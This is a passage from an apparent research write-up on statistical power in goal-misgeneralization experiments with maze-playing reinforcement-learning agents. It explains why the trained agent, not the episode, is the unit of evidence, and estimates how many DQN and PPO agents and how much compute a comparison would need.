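How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained only about 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly it preferred a yellow gem to the red line. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have been looking for lines as well as green.

The unit of evidence is therefore the trained agent and not the episode. If researchers train $n$ agents and test each in $m$ episodes, the standard error of a family's average preference is roughly

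$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nm}}$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the spread between agents and $\sigma_e$ the spread between one agent's episodes. Suppose half of a family's agents reach the red object first in 80 per cent of levels, and the other half do so in 20 per cent. Then $\sigma_a$ is 0.3. With five agents and 1,000 episodes each, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Treating the 5,000 episodes as independent would give 0.7 points, making the result look 19 times as precise as it is. Running more episodes would barely help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from having only five agents.

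A rough calculation shows how many agents a comparison needs. Suppose researchers classify each trained agent as pursuing either the proxy or the intended goal. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about this many agents per family:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

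If 70 per cent of DQN agents and 50 per cent of PPO agents pursued the proxy, a study would need about 90 agents per family to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were 60 and 50 per cent, it would need about 385. Procgen studies commonly use five training runs per algorithm, which is enough to detect only very large differences. If all five DQN agents pursued the proxy, a standard exact test would find a significant difference only if at most one of the five PPO agents did.

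This is practical in simple mazes. One training run took Ramanauskas and Şimşek about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours in the original Maze test. At those speeds, training 90 agents in each of the two families on one processor would take 120 hours in the simple mazes and 7,200 hours (300 days) in the original. DQN may take longer to train than PPO, and each variant in the second set of experiments would need its own group of agents.

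Detecting rare goals would require training far more agents. Among 512 agents that had learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Researchers would have to train about 1,500 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one of a kind that appears once in 500 runs.
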